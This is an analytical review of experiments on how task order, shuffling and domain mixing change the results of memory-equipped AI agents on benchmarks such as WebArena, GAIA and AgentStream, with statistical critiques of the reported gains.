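$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

They estimated $\beta$ for new tasks from features that a language model graded, and measured how often the prediction ranked a success above a failure, where 0.5 is chance. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the problem statement alone gave 0.786. Adding the solution, the tests and the state of the code raised this to 0.845. On GSO, where agents have to make programs faster, the same additions raised it from 0.710 to 0.774. A prediction that used only each agent's average success rate scored 0.718 on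 GSO, so the problem statement didn't help there.

The reference-code rating has a different weakness, which is that a higher rating evidently doesn't mean harder problems for these models, at least when one set is compared with another. The rating counts features such as function calls, conditions and loops in the reference solution. By that count, LeetCode is the hardest DSEval set, averaging 56.0 against Kaggle's 35.9, yet without memory both Claude and Llama solved a far larger share of the LeetCode problems than of the Kaggle problems.

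Human labels, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out, mainly reflect what people find difficult. Pass rates avoid this by using models as the yardstick. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines the difficulty of a problem $p$ as the share of a group of reference models $M$ that get it wrong:

$$\widehat{D}_M(p) = \frac{\text{number of models in } M \text{ that fail } p}{|M|}.$$

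Difficulty ratings based on the performance of a group of models depend on which models are in the group, and they can go out of date. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for traces of human-rated and performance-based difficulty in the internal activity of a small mathematics model during training. As the model improved, the trace of human-rated difficulty grew clearer, while the trace of performance-based difficulty faded. An evaluator can instead rate tasks by the tested agent's own success rate without memory. Ye and colleagues did this to see how difficulty varied along a benchmark's default order. This method matches the rating to the agent, but the agent must attempt every task beforehand.

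None of these methods accounts for how memory changes a task's difficulty. In the invented example with tasks A, B and C, a good curriculum would have to reflect the fact that A helps with B, and a separate difficulty score for each task doesn't include that information.

### SMITH: letting other agents rate the tasks

In *Unifying Dynamic Tool Creation and Cross-Task Experience Sharing Through Cognitive Memory Architecture*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume that every task has prerequisites, which are other tasks whose completion makes it significantly easier. Their agent, SMITH, sorts tasks by difficulty rather than trying to identify these prerequisites, and relies on the easier tasks to prepare it for the harder ones.

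SMITH writes its own tools as code, stores a record of each task it completes, and retrieves similar records later. Liu and colleagues tested it on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose practical questions require web searches, file reading and other tools. GAIA's questions were already sorted by hand into three levels of difficulty. To get ratings better suited to agents, Liu and colleagues first ran two simpler agents on the questions, one that makes a plan and then carries it out, and one that decides each step after seeing the result of the last. From each agent they obtained a probability that a question belonged to each of four new levels. They took a weighted average of the two agents' probabilities and assigned each question to its most probable level. SMITH starts at the lowest level and moves up according to its recent success rate.

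The full SMITH system answered 81.8 percent of the questions correctly. It scored 71.5 percent without the curriculum and 67.9 percent without the memory of earlier tasks. The curriculum can help only through that memory, so 67.9 percent can serve as the no-memory baseline, although SMITH still had tools and examples prepared in advance. Measured from that baseline, memory added 3.6 points without the curriculum, and the curriculum added another 10.3. Task order would then account for about three quarters of the total gain, compared with roughly 30 percent for DSMentor across its four sets.

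The SMITH figure is much less reliable. Liu and colleagues do not specify which order the agent followed without the curriculum. Their scores correspond to whole numbers of questions (135, 118 and 112 out of 165), which is consistent with single runs, and they set the models to give varied output. If the questions were independent, the difference between 81.8 and 71.5 percent would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because an early success or failure changes what the agent can retrieve later. A few shuffled runs would show whether 71.5 percent is typical of an unsorted order or unusually low.

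## Web agents whose gains vanished when tasks were shuffled

The DSMentor experiments measured what sorting a list of problems adds. Ye and colleagues at Salesforce instead shuffled web tasks on which two memory methods had done well in the default order. On WebArena, the better method scored 1.5 points above the no-memory baseline in the default order, but averaged 4.5 points below it across two shuffled orders. The fall is too large to be luck in individual runs, but memory may not account for all of it, because the comparison lacks a no-memory baseline for the shuffled orders.

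### What the two methods store

Agent Workflow Memory stores routines called workflows. Each workflow has a goal in plain words and a list of steps, and each step includes a description of the page, the reasoning and the action to take. A language model extracts the workflow from a successful attempt and replaces details such as "dry cat food" with a placeholder for any product, so that the routine fits other requests. The agent's prompt for each later task includes every stored workflow. Wang and colleagues, who developed the method, kept the collection small by giving each website its own memory.

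With GPT-4, Wang and colleagues' agent solved 35.5 percent of WebArena's tasks. The best earlier agent without hand-written knowledge of the sites had solved 23.5 percent, and its text-only version, which received web pages in the same form as Wang's agent, solved 15.0 percent. Repetition could explain some of the gain, since WebArena's designers made several tasks from each template by filling in different details. To check, Wang and colleagues ran their agent on 197 tasks, one from each template. It solved 33.2 percent, compared with 20.5 percent for the text-only version of the earlier agent, so the method also helps across templates.

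The second method, *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), stores general lessons. The agent's own model judges each attempt and writes up to three memory items about it, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The advice explains what worked or, if the attempt failed, how to avoid the mistake. ReasoningBank never deletes or merges items.

When a new task arrives, ReasoningBank compares its wording with that of every past task and by default retrieves the items stored from the closest match. An agent with hundreds of stored items therefore sees about three at a time. On WebArena's shopping tasks, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0 percent without memory, 49.7 percent with items from one past task, and 44.4 percent with items from four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra items bring in conflicts or noise. The default setting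 also makes the agent's performance on each task depend heavily on how it did on the most similar earlier task.

The judge was right only 72.7 percent of the time on the shopping tasks, but this seems to have done little harm. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70 and 90 percent, the agent's success rate stayed about the same. On 684 WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank raised the score of an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7 to 53.9 percent.

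### The re-test

Ye and colleagues tested both methods on WebArena, VisualWebArena and SCUBA. VisualWebArena has 910 web tasks that also require the agent to interpret images. SCUBA had 267 tasks in software for managing customer relations after the researchers removed outdated ones. The small model GPT-5-mini carried out the tasks and wrote the memories. When it wrote them, the researchers gave it the benchmark's pass-or-fail result for each attempt, because they found a model's judgments too noisy. This removes most false successes from memory, so if anything it should have helped the two methods.

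They ran each condition three times. All three benchmarks ran in the default order, and WebArena and VisualWebArena also ran in two shuffled orders.

The default order turned out to be an unintended curriculum. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of the agent without memory as a moving average over 30 tasks. In two of the three plots, it started near 75 percent and fell below 40 percent after about task 150. In the third, it also started high but then rose and fell several times. They suspect the benchmarks' writers simply began with easy tasks. An agent that works through the list in order therefore fills its memory mostly with successes before it reaches the difficult tasks.

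The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved on the two benchmarks that they shuffled.

| Benchmark and method | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, no memory | 54.8 | not reported | not reported |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, no memory | 54.9 | not reported | not reported |
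| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

Even in the default order, the two methods gained little or nothing over the baseline. Agent Workflow Memory scored slightly below it on all three benchmarks. ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena with a p-value of 0.23, meaning that if memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23 percent of the time. With six runs instead of three, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07. More surprisingly, both methods fell well below the baseline when the tasks were in a random order.

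On VisualWebArena, shuffling lowered Agent Workflow Memory's score by about two points, but ReasoningBank did slightly better in both shuffled orders than in the default one. On WebArena, however, ReasoningBank lost more from shuffling than Agent Workflow Memory did. The results therefore don't support the idea that ReasoningBank is less sensitive to order because it shows the agent only the closest match, while Agent Workflow Memory puts every workflow in the prompt.

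### Why the original gains shrank

Ye and colleagues attribute the small gains in the default order to a stronger baseline. Their agent solved 55.3 percent of tasks without memory, on a subset comparable to the one in *ReasoningBank*, while Ouyang and colleagues reported 53.9 percent with memory. An agent that can already search a shop or filter a list has less to learn from its memory of past tasks.

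This can't be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues also ran ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the original experiments. The baseline was 49.0 percent, a little above the original 46.7, yet memory added 2.0 points instead of 7.2. The original test left out the map tasks, but the gain in the re-test is still just under two points when those tasks are removed. The remaining difference may come from the software around the model, or from chance, since studies of web agents have usually reported a single run.

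A third method lets the agent reflect after each task and write notes and skills to files, which it can later edit. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office software, this method lowered the overall score from 24.5 to 22.3 percent with the open model GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5 to 29.7 percent with GPT-5.4-mini. Ye and colleagues did not vary the task order in this experiment. They also did not shuffle the tasks for Synapse, an older method that shows the agent complete past attempts, although it had the best score on SCUBA, at 33.2 percent against a baseline of 29.7.

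### Where the points were lost

Shuffling also lowered ReasoningBank's scores with the two other models that Ye and colleagues tried on WebArena. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score fell from 40.5 to 37.0 percent, against a baseline of 40.6. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 51.0 to 48.0 percent, only one point below the baseline of 49.0. Ye and colleagues ran these two models in only the first of the shuffled orders.

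The results for each website show a pattern that isn't visible in the averages. The table gives the change in ReasoningBank's score, in percentage points, from the default order to the first shuffle.

| WebArena site (tasks) | GPT-5-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (187) | −10.4 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Shop administration (182) | −4.6 | −8.6 | −2.1 |
| GitLab, a site for software projects (180) | −13.6 | −7.9 | −6.9 |
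| Map (109) | −1.8 | +3.9 | 0.0 |
| Reddit-style forum (106) | +1.5 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| Tasks across several sites (48) | −0.7 | +4.1 | +2.0 |
| All (812) | −6.5 | −3.5 | −3.0 |

Almost all of the loss is on the shop, its administration pages and GitLab, where all three models lost points. Changes on the remaining tasks are small and go in both directions. With GPT-5-mini, the GitLab score fell 13.0 points under the second shuffle, nearly the same as under the first. Something about the default order evidently helps agents on these three sites, and both shuffles removed it. One possibility is that easy tasks come first, but Ye and colleagues did not test this separately. They could have done so by sorting the tasks by the baseline's success rate and then reversing that order, as the DSMentor experiments did with their difficulty ratings.

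### How much identical runs differ

Agents with memory can score differently across runs of the same tasks in the same order. On GitLab, the best and worst of three baseline runs were 4.4 points apart, and with ReasoningBank the gap was 7.8 points. An evaluator who ran each condition only once could report either a sizable gain or a loss for the same system.

The randomness starts with individual tasks. Without memory, GPT-5-mini solved 65.4 percent of WebArena's tasks at least once in three attempts but only 43.3 percent in all three, so its result varied on more than a fifth of the tasks. Over a long list of tasks, these variations partly cancel out for an agent without memory, but they affect later tasks when the agent has memory.

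To see how this limits a comparison, take the standard deviation of ReasoningBank's three GitLab runs in the default order, which was 3.3 points. If two conditions each have that standard deviation and three runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{3.3^2}{3}+\frac{3.3^2}{3}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}.$$

With so few runs, a difference has to be at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 7.5 points, to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

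Even this is probably too optimistic, because the reported standard deviations seem to come from dividing by the number of runs, three, instead of by two, the usual correction for a small sample. On the shopping tasks, the three baseline runs spanned 3.74 points and the reported standard deviation is 1.53. With the correction, it would be at least 1.87. The same correction raises the standard error in the GitLab example from 2.7 to 3.3 points, so ReasoningBank's gain of 5.4 points on GitLab in the default order could easily be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the drop of 13.6 points after the first shuffle.

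Scores for the whole benchmark vary less between runs, because ups and downs on different sites partly cancel. If the sites vary independently, the corrected standard error for comparing ReasoningBank in the first shuffled order with the baseline is about 0.7 points. The observed drop of 5.0 points is too large to be explained by run-to-run noise.

It is less clear whether memory itself makes scores more variable. Ye and colleagues compared the standard deviation with and without memory for both methods on 12 groups of tasks. It was higher with memory in 17 of the 24 cases, lower in five and unchanged in two. But three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and both methods share the same baseline runs, so an unusually steady baseline affects both comparisons. On SCUBA's administration tasks, the baseline's standard deviation was only 0.3 points, and both methods had standard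 deviations at least five times as large. The evidence was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank raised the standard deviation in 7 of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Two shuffles are also a very small sample of orders. If they are treated as random draws, a 95 percent confidence interval for ReasoningBank's average score over all possible shuffles runs from about 44.5 to 56.0, which includes the baseline of 54.8. The interval is wide mainly because two scores give little information about how much scores vary between shuffles. Because the two shuffles had similar losses on the same sites, a third would probably also score below the default order, but the average loss of 4.5 points against the baseline is only a rough estimate.

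### Wrong lessons as a possible cause

Ye and colleagues read some of the agents' memories and found many lessons that sounded sensible but didn't fit the situation. They blame underspecification, meaning that the model that writes the memories has too little information about what the task required or what the agent can do.

For example, the model wrote advice to use APIs, which let programs exchange data with a website directly, even though the agents could only use a browser. It did so because ReasoningBank's instructions for writing memories don't mention this restriction, and the agents retrieved such advice more and more often as a run went on. Other memories contained advice to ask the user for confirmation. No user was there to answer, so an agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

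Unclear tasks led to other mistakes. One task on the shopping site read, "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." To pass, the agent had to find a mouth guard in the shop. Instead, it gave general medical advice without opening the shop's pages, and failed. It then stored a lesson to gather details about a patient before offering treatment, which was useless for finding products.

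The benchmark's grading could also mislead the agent. When asked how much a customer had spent at a shop on a certain day, the agent correctly answered $0.00, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure because the expected answer was "0". The agent concluded that it should have looked for purchases under other accounts. The haversine shortcut on the map site got into memory through the opposite error. The agent had to check whether a drive from Pittsburgh's airport to a university takes less than an hour. It estimated the time from the straight-line distance of 21.7 kilometers, multiplied by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road. The attempt passed because the grader only required the word "yes".

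These examples show how a memory can do harm, but they don't explain why shuffled orders were worse, because the same kinds of bad advice can arise in the default order. The haversine lesson may have contributed to ReasoningBank's low score on map tasks in the default order, 48.6 percent against a baseline of 53.2. In the two shuffled orders, the map scores were 46.8 and 51.7 percent, about the same on average.

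Underspecification could still produce an order effect if agents learn worse lessons when they meet hard tasks early. After a failure, the model has to guess what went wrong, and a poorly informed guess is likely to be wrong. In a shuffled order, more of these guesses would enter memory near the start and influence the rest of the run. Ye and colleagues did not report how many bad lessons each order produced, which would have tested this directly.

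Repeated templates don't easily explain the lost gains either. If a template has four versions, the agent sees three of them after at least one other, whatever the order. Shuffling therefore doesn't reduce the number of tasks for which the agent has another version in memory.

### A partial repair

To test their explanation, Ye and colleagues gave the model more information when it wrote ReasoningBank's memories. They added each grading criterion with its result, and reports of failed actions, such as trying to type in a text box that had disappeared. They also changed the instructions to ask for reusable procedures and descriptions of how the site is organized, and to forbid advice about APIs, other websites or confirmation from a user.

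Each addition helped a little in the first shuffled order. Together they raised the score there from 49.8 to 52.7 percent and raised it by 1.1 points in the second shuffled order, while the score in the default order stayed about the same. Ye and colleagues report that the additions closed 31 percent of the loss, apparently measured from ReasoningBank's score in the default order. Measured from the no-memory baseline, the additions recovered about 44 percent of the loss across the two shuffled orders, but the agent still scored 2.1 points below the baseline in the first and 3.0 points below it in the second.

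The repair changed only the contents of memory and helped only in the shuffled orders, which is some evidence that those contents contribute to the order effect. It is not a realistic fix, because an agent in ordinary use has no grading criteria to consult. Benchmark criteria can also contain the expected answer, such as the name of a best-selling product, which could help the agent with a later version of the same task.

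### The missing baseline

Like Voyager's Minecraft world, WebArena's sites keep the changes that agents make, so task order could affect even an agent without memory. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which describes software for testing web agents, explains that evaluators need to restore the WebArena and VisualWebArena sites before testing the next agent, so that it doesn't inherit edits such as a changed user profile. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) repeats shuffled WebArena tasks over three rounds and restores the sites between rounds because many of the task templates alter them.

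Restoring the sites between runs or rounds does not undo changes made partway through. Suppose one task has the agent open a new issue in a GitLab project, and another has it count the project's issues. The benchmark's expected count is correct only if the counting task comes first. Otherwise, an agent can count correctly and still fail, whether or not it has a memory. If the default order puts most questions before the tasks that edit the site, shuffling would lower scores for agents with and without memory.

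Ye and colleagues treat the baseline's tasks as independent of one another and report a single baseline for all three orders. Their measured loss therefore combines two effects. Writing $M$ for the score with memory and $N$ for the score without it,

$$M_{\text{shuffled}} - N_{\text{default}} = (M_{\text{shuffled}} - N_{\text{shuffled}}) + (N_{\text{shuffled}} - N_{\text{default}}).$$

The left side is −4.5 points for ReasoningBank. The first bracket is the true memory gain in a shuffled order, and the second is the effect of shuffling on an agent without memory. The 4.5-point loss is entirely due to memory if the second bracket is zero, and entirely due to shuffling making the benchmark harder if it is −4.5.

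The existing results are consistent with both effects. Both methods lost similar amounts on WebArena, and three models lost points on the same three sites, as we would expect if changes to those sites caused part of the loss. But such changes should affect both methods in roughly the same way, and on VisualWebArena one method lost points after shuffling while the other gained slightly. Agent Workflow Memory also lost 6.5 points on WebArena's map tasks in the first shuffled order, although tasks that ask for routes and distances change little on the site. The partial success of the repair also suggests that memory contributed to the losses.

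Running the agent without memory in both shuffled orders would measure the second bracket directly. Ye and colleagues put the cost of one such run at about $25, so three runs in each order would cost about $150.

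## AgentStream: one domain at a time or all domains mixed

Ye and colleagues shuffled tasks within one benchmark at a time, but an agent in use may rely on one memory for work as different as repairing software and handling customer complaints. For AgentStream, Yan and colleagues tested five memory methods on tasks from six benchmarks, either one domain at a time or with all domains mixed. Mixing lowered the scores of a method that puts its whole memory in the prompt, and slightly raised the average scores of methods that retrieve a few entries. Only the drop is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

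### Three streams from the same 300 tasks

AgentStream takes 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks. The agent operates simulated apps (AppWorld), calls software functions (BFCL), does research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus), answers expert-level academic questions (HLE), repairs software (SWE-bench Verified) and handles customer service for a telecom company (τ²-bench).

In the *separate* streams, the agent keeps a different memory for each benchmark. In the *sequential* stream, it works through the six benchmarks in the order just given and keeps one memory throughout. In the *mixed* stream, it also keeps one memory, but all 300 tasks are shuffled together. Yan and colleagues ran each arrangement with three random seeds, each giving a different task order. For a given seed, each benchmark's tasks come in the same relative order in all three arrangements.

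The sequential and mixed streams contain the same tasks in a different order, so the difference between their scores is an order effect. The separate streams also change what the memory contains, as if someone cleared it whenever the domain changed. Clearing memory this way requires knowing each task's domain, which an agent in ordinary use may not know.

The agents received no correct answers or official results, so they learned only from what happened while they worked and their own judgment of it. This is closer to ordinary use than learning from the pass-or-fail results that Ye and colleagues supplied.

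The table gives the average memory gain in percentage points. The no-memory baselines were 45.8 percent for GPT-5.4, 56.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63.9 for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Average over | Separate | Sequential | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and methods | +1.37 | +0.75 | +0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |
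| ACE | +2.28 | +2.26 | −1.26 |
| Harness | +1.91 | −0.86 | +1.01 |
| A-Mem | +1.93 | +1.71 | +2.22 |
| ReasoningBank | +0.78 | +0.46 | +1.79 |
| AutoSkill | −0.07 | +0.19 | +0.72 |

Separate memories beat the baseline most often, in 34 of the 45 combinations of model, method and seed, compared with 28 for each of the other arrangements.

### Whole memory in the prompt, or a few retrieved entries

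ACE keeps a playbook, a growing list of short pieces of advice. After each task, the model reviews its attempt, marks the entries that helped or misled it, and adds any missing advice. The whole playbook goes into the prompt for every task. By the end of the mixed stream, the playbook held 209 entries with Gemini, 552 with GPT-5.4 and 1,251 with Claude. Harness, which revises the agent's instructions, skills and memory together, also puts what it has learned directly into the prompt.

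A-Mem stores experiences as linked notes and revises old notes as new ones arrive. For each task, the agent sees only the notes that A-Mem retrieves as relevant. ReasoningBank and AutoSkill, which stores reusable skills, also retrieve only some of what they store.

With GPT-5.4, mixing the domains had opposite effects on ACE and A-Mem. The table gives their average scores in percent, first on all six benchmarks and then without τ²-bench.

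| GPT-5.4 with | Separate | Sequential | Mixed | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, six benchmarks | 47.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 45.8 |
| A-Mem, six benchmarks | 47.7 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 45.8 |
| ACE, without τ²-bench | 43.8 | 44.3 | 41.1 | 44.9 |
| A-Mem, without τ²-bench | 47.2 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 44.9 |

On all six benchmarks, the two methods scored about the same when the domains were kept separate, but A-Mem scored 8 points higher when they were mixed.

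Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent has to read. With separate memories, every entry in ACE's playbook comes from the same kind of task as the current one. In the mixed stream, about five sixths of the earlier tasks came from other benchmarks, and the prompt also includes the advice from those tasks. A retrieval method can leave out most of that advice. Yan and colleagues add that a varied stream helps retrieval methods form lessons that apply across domains.

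Much of this contrast depends on τ²-bench, as the last two rows of the table show. Without it, A-Mem does better with separate memories than in the mixed stream, and its lead over ACE in the mixed stream shrinks from 8 points to about 4. The three A-Mem runs with separate memories scored 12, 54 and 84 percent on τ²-bench, a standard deviation of 36 points. The mixed runs scored 82, 94 and 52. Part of this variation may come from GPT-5.4, which plays the simulated customer and can reply differently from run to run. With Gemini and Claude, A-Mem did about a point better with separate memories than in the mixed stream.

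The evidence that mixing hurts ACE is stronger. ACE scored lower in the mixed stream than with separate memories on all three models. Excluding τ²-bench, it still scored 1.9 to 2.7 points lower on all three. It did better with separate memories in seven of the nine pairs of runs.

The mixed stream beat separate memories in seven of nine pairs for both ReasoningBank and AutoSkill, but by only 1.0 and 0.8 points on average, respectively. A fair coin lands heads at least seven times in nine about 9 percent of the time, so neither result is strong evidence by itself. The two together are more persuasive, although they may not be independent because the methods used the same seeds.

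It is also unclear why retrieval methods should do better in a mixed stream than in one that covers one domain at a time. Each benchmark's tasks come in the same relative order in both streams, so a method that retrieved only entries from the current benchmark, and never let other benchmarks affect them, would have the same memories to draw on. If the advantage is real, some lessons from one domain must help in another. Counting how often the agent retrieved lessons from other domains, and whether it then succeeded, would test this.

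### Does clutter explain ACE's loss?

ACE gained 2.26 points in the sequential stream but lost 1.26 in the mixed one, even though the average number of earlier tasks from other benchmarks is the same in both. Take any two tasks from different benchmarks. Whichever comes second has the other before it. There are 15 pairs of benchmarks and 50 × 50 pairs of tasks for each, so the average over all 300 tasks is

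$$\frac{15 \times 50 \times 50}{300} = 125$$

earlier tasks from other benchmarks, whatever the order. The order only changes how they are distributed. In the sequential stream, AppWorld has none before it and τ²-bench has 250. In the mixed stream, every benchmark has about 125 on average.

Clutter could still explain the loss if a moderate amount of unrelated advice causes most of the harm. ACE would then do better on the first benchmarks in the sequential stream, while its playbook contained little unrelated advice, and about as badly on the later ones as in the mixed stream. The scores partly fit this. On AppWorld and BFCL, the first two benchmarks, ACE did better in the sequential stream with all three models, by 19 points on BFCL with Gemini. On SWE-bench Verified, the fifth, the two streams were about level for GPT-5.4 and Claude. But on τ²-bench, Claude scored 91.3 percent in the sequential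 stream, where the playbook already contained advice from five other benchmarks, and 72.0 percent in the mixed stream. Perhaps ACE writes more useful advice when it works on many similar tasks in a row, though Yan and colleagues did not test this.

### Mixed against sequential

The average score was higher on the mixed stream than on the sequential stream in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Yan and colleagues had expected the mixed stream to be the hardest. They suggest that the variety of tasks makes up for the interference between domains.

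This finding is weak because the mixed stream's average gain was only 0.15 points higher, and one bad run is enough to account for that. In the sequential stream, Claude with Harness scored 94, 42 and 86 percent on τ²-bench. If the second run had scored 90, the average of the other two, the sequential stream's average gain would have risen by 0.18 points and exceeded the mixed stream's. ACE had the largest difference of any method, and its gain was 3.5 points higher in the sequential stream.

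Yan and colleagues also used only one of the 720 possible orders of the six benchmarks. The seeds reshuffled only the tasks within each benchmark. τ²-bench, whose scores vary most, always came last, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of coming last from the effect of the benchmark itself. Another order, such as one with τ²-bench first, might have put the sequential stream clearly ahead or clearly behind.

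Because the fixed order always puts AppWorld first, the agent starts AppWorld's 50 tasks with an empty memory and meets them in the same order in both the sequential stream and the setup with separate memories. The two AppWorld scores can therefore differ only by chance, which makes them useful for estimating noise. Across the 45 pairs, they differed by 2.4 points on average and by as much as 7.

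These pairs make it possible to estimate the order effect within AppWorld. They imply a standard deviation of about 2.2 points from chance alone. Between seeds, where the order changes as well, it was about 3.4 points. If chance and order act independently, the order of the tasks contributes

$$\sqrt{3.4^2 - 2.2^2} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}.$$

The figure of 2.6 points is a rough estimate for 50 tasks and may be too high. It could also understate the variation due to chance, because six pairs have identical scores and the researchers may have used one run for both arrangements. Still, 2.6 points is larger than the average gain from memory in any of the three arrangements.

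### Do mid-strength models gain most?

Gemini gained 2.4 points on average across the three arrangements, compared with 1.2 for Claude, which had the higher baseline. GPT-5.4, with the lowest baseline, lost 0.6. Yan and colleagues argue that a weak model fails too often to collect useful experience, while a strong one has less left to learn. The difference between Gemini and Claude was largest in the mixed stream, at 1.5 points.

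Three models are very few for a claim about model strength, and their ranking depends on the choice of benchmarks, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5.4 ranks last because it scored 2 percent on HLE, where Gemini scored 52, and 50 percent on τ²-bench, where Gemini scored 90. On the other four benchmarks, GPT-5.4 averaged about 6 points more than Gemini. Its HLE results also contradict the explanation, because all five methods raised its score in every arrangement, from 2 percent without memory to between 4.7 and 14.7 percent.

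Gemini's larger gain depends heavily on one baseline score. Gemini scored 34 percent on BrowseComp-Plus without memory and averaged 44 percent with it, and this difference accounts for almost three quarters of its total gain. Yan and colleagues report no spread for the baselines. If Gemini had answered four more of the 50 questions correctly without memory, its average gain would have been smaller than Claude's.

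The best method also varied by model. A-Mem was the only method that helped GPT-5.4 on average, though it cost nearly six times as much per task as the baseline in the run with reported costs. With Gemini, it was the worst of the five methods. The gap between the best and worst methods was 5.3 points with GPT-5.4 but only 0.9 with Claude.

### Grouping tasks when the agent's actions are fixed

In AgentStream, changing the task order can change which tasks the agent solves and therefore what it learns. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) removes that possibility. It aims to make agents faster by having a small model guess the next step while the agent or its environment is still busy. The system starts work based on the guess and discards that work unless the guess is exactly right, so the guesses don't change how the agent acts.

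The small model, GPT-4.1-mini, uses a memory of past tasks to help it guess. Li and colleagues recorded the main agent's attempts once and replayed them in three orders: default, shuffled, and grouped by task type. The scores below are the percentage of guesses that were exactly right when the small model used all parts of the memory. Replaying the same recordings in a different order could not change the task success rate, which was 100% on ALFWorld.

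| Benchmark | Default | Shuffled | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 40.0 | 42.4 | 38.0 |
| PDDL (planning puzzles) | 33.8 | 36.9 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions researched on Wikipedia) | 27.5 | 28.8 | 25.8 |
| τ²-bench | 19.9 | 17.6 | 17.4 |
| WebArena | 23.5 | 23.7 | 23.8 |
| VisualWebArena | 16.2 | 16.8 | 16.4 |

On ALFWorld, the small model correctly predicted the environment's next message 42.4 percent of the time with shuffled tasks and 38.0 percent with grouped ones. Without memory, its accuracy stayed between 15.5 and 16.3 percent in all three orders, so differences in the tasks' predictability do not explain the gap. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points across three copies of the predictor working side by side in the default order. But Li and colleagues tried only one shuffle, so we don't know how much accuracy varies from one shuffle to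 another.

They suggest that grouping makes the early memory less varied. The counting argument about benchmarks supports this. The tenth heating task comes after nine other heating tasks in any order. Grouping changes only how many tasks of other types come before it, which is none if heating is the first group and all of them if it is the last. If the first few examples of other types help the most, it is better to spread each type evenly over the stream.

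This advantage would mostly disappear by the end of the stream, when the memory holds the same recorded attempts regardless of their order, though the records of the predictor's own mistakes could still differ. Li and colleagues scored the guesses during the stream, so they did not measure whether the finished memory was any better.

### Grouping tasks by environment

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) did test the finished memory in *LifeMem*, and the grouped order performed better. They built the memory from about 12,500 recorded attempts in ten environments, then tested the agent on 1,230 other tasks from nine of those environments. Here too, the order could not change which attempts succeeded.

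LifeMem groups attempts that share a way of working into clusters, even if they come from different environments. For each new attempt, a small model looks at the clusters that hold the most similar stored attempts, then adds the attempt to one of those clusters or starts a new one. If a cluster has more than 50 attempts and is varied enough, a larger model splits it. For each cluster, a model then writes a skill consisting of a few general rules. At test time, the agent sees the most similar stored attempts from the same environment, along with the skills of their clusters.

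The grouped order goes through one environment at a time, with similar environments next to each other. The random order shuffles all the attempts. The batched order is also random, but LifeMem holds attempts in a separate buffer of five for each kind of task and stores each batch together. The table gives test scores in percent, with the environments listed in the grouped order.

| Environment | GPT-4o-mini: grouped | Batched | Random | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: grouped | Batched | Random |
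|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 58.2 | 52.2 | 44.0 | 55.2 | 58.2 | 42.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 33.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 54.7 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| API-Bank | 45.4 | 43.9 | 44.3 | 39.3 | 45.4 | 43.9 |
| τ-bench | 30.4 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 66.1 | 60.9 | 63.5 |
| HotpotQA | 42.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 40.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| WebShop | 37.0 | 35.0 | 31.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| ToolQA | 68.8 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
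| MiniWoB++ | 78.7 | 78.7 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 62.5 |
| Mind2Web | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Average** | 44.1 | 41.6 | 39.6 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 44.3 |

Without memory, the averages were 28.8 for GPT-4o-mini and 41.1 for DeepSeek. GPT-4o-mini therefore keeps most of its gain from memory in random order, but DeepSeek's gain falls by more than half, from 6.9 points to 3.2. Scores on ALFWorld, the first environment in the grouped order, were 13 to 14 points lower with both models when the order was random, so better recall of the latest material does not fully explain the advantage of grouping.

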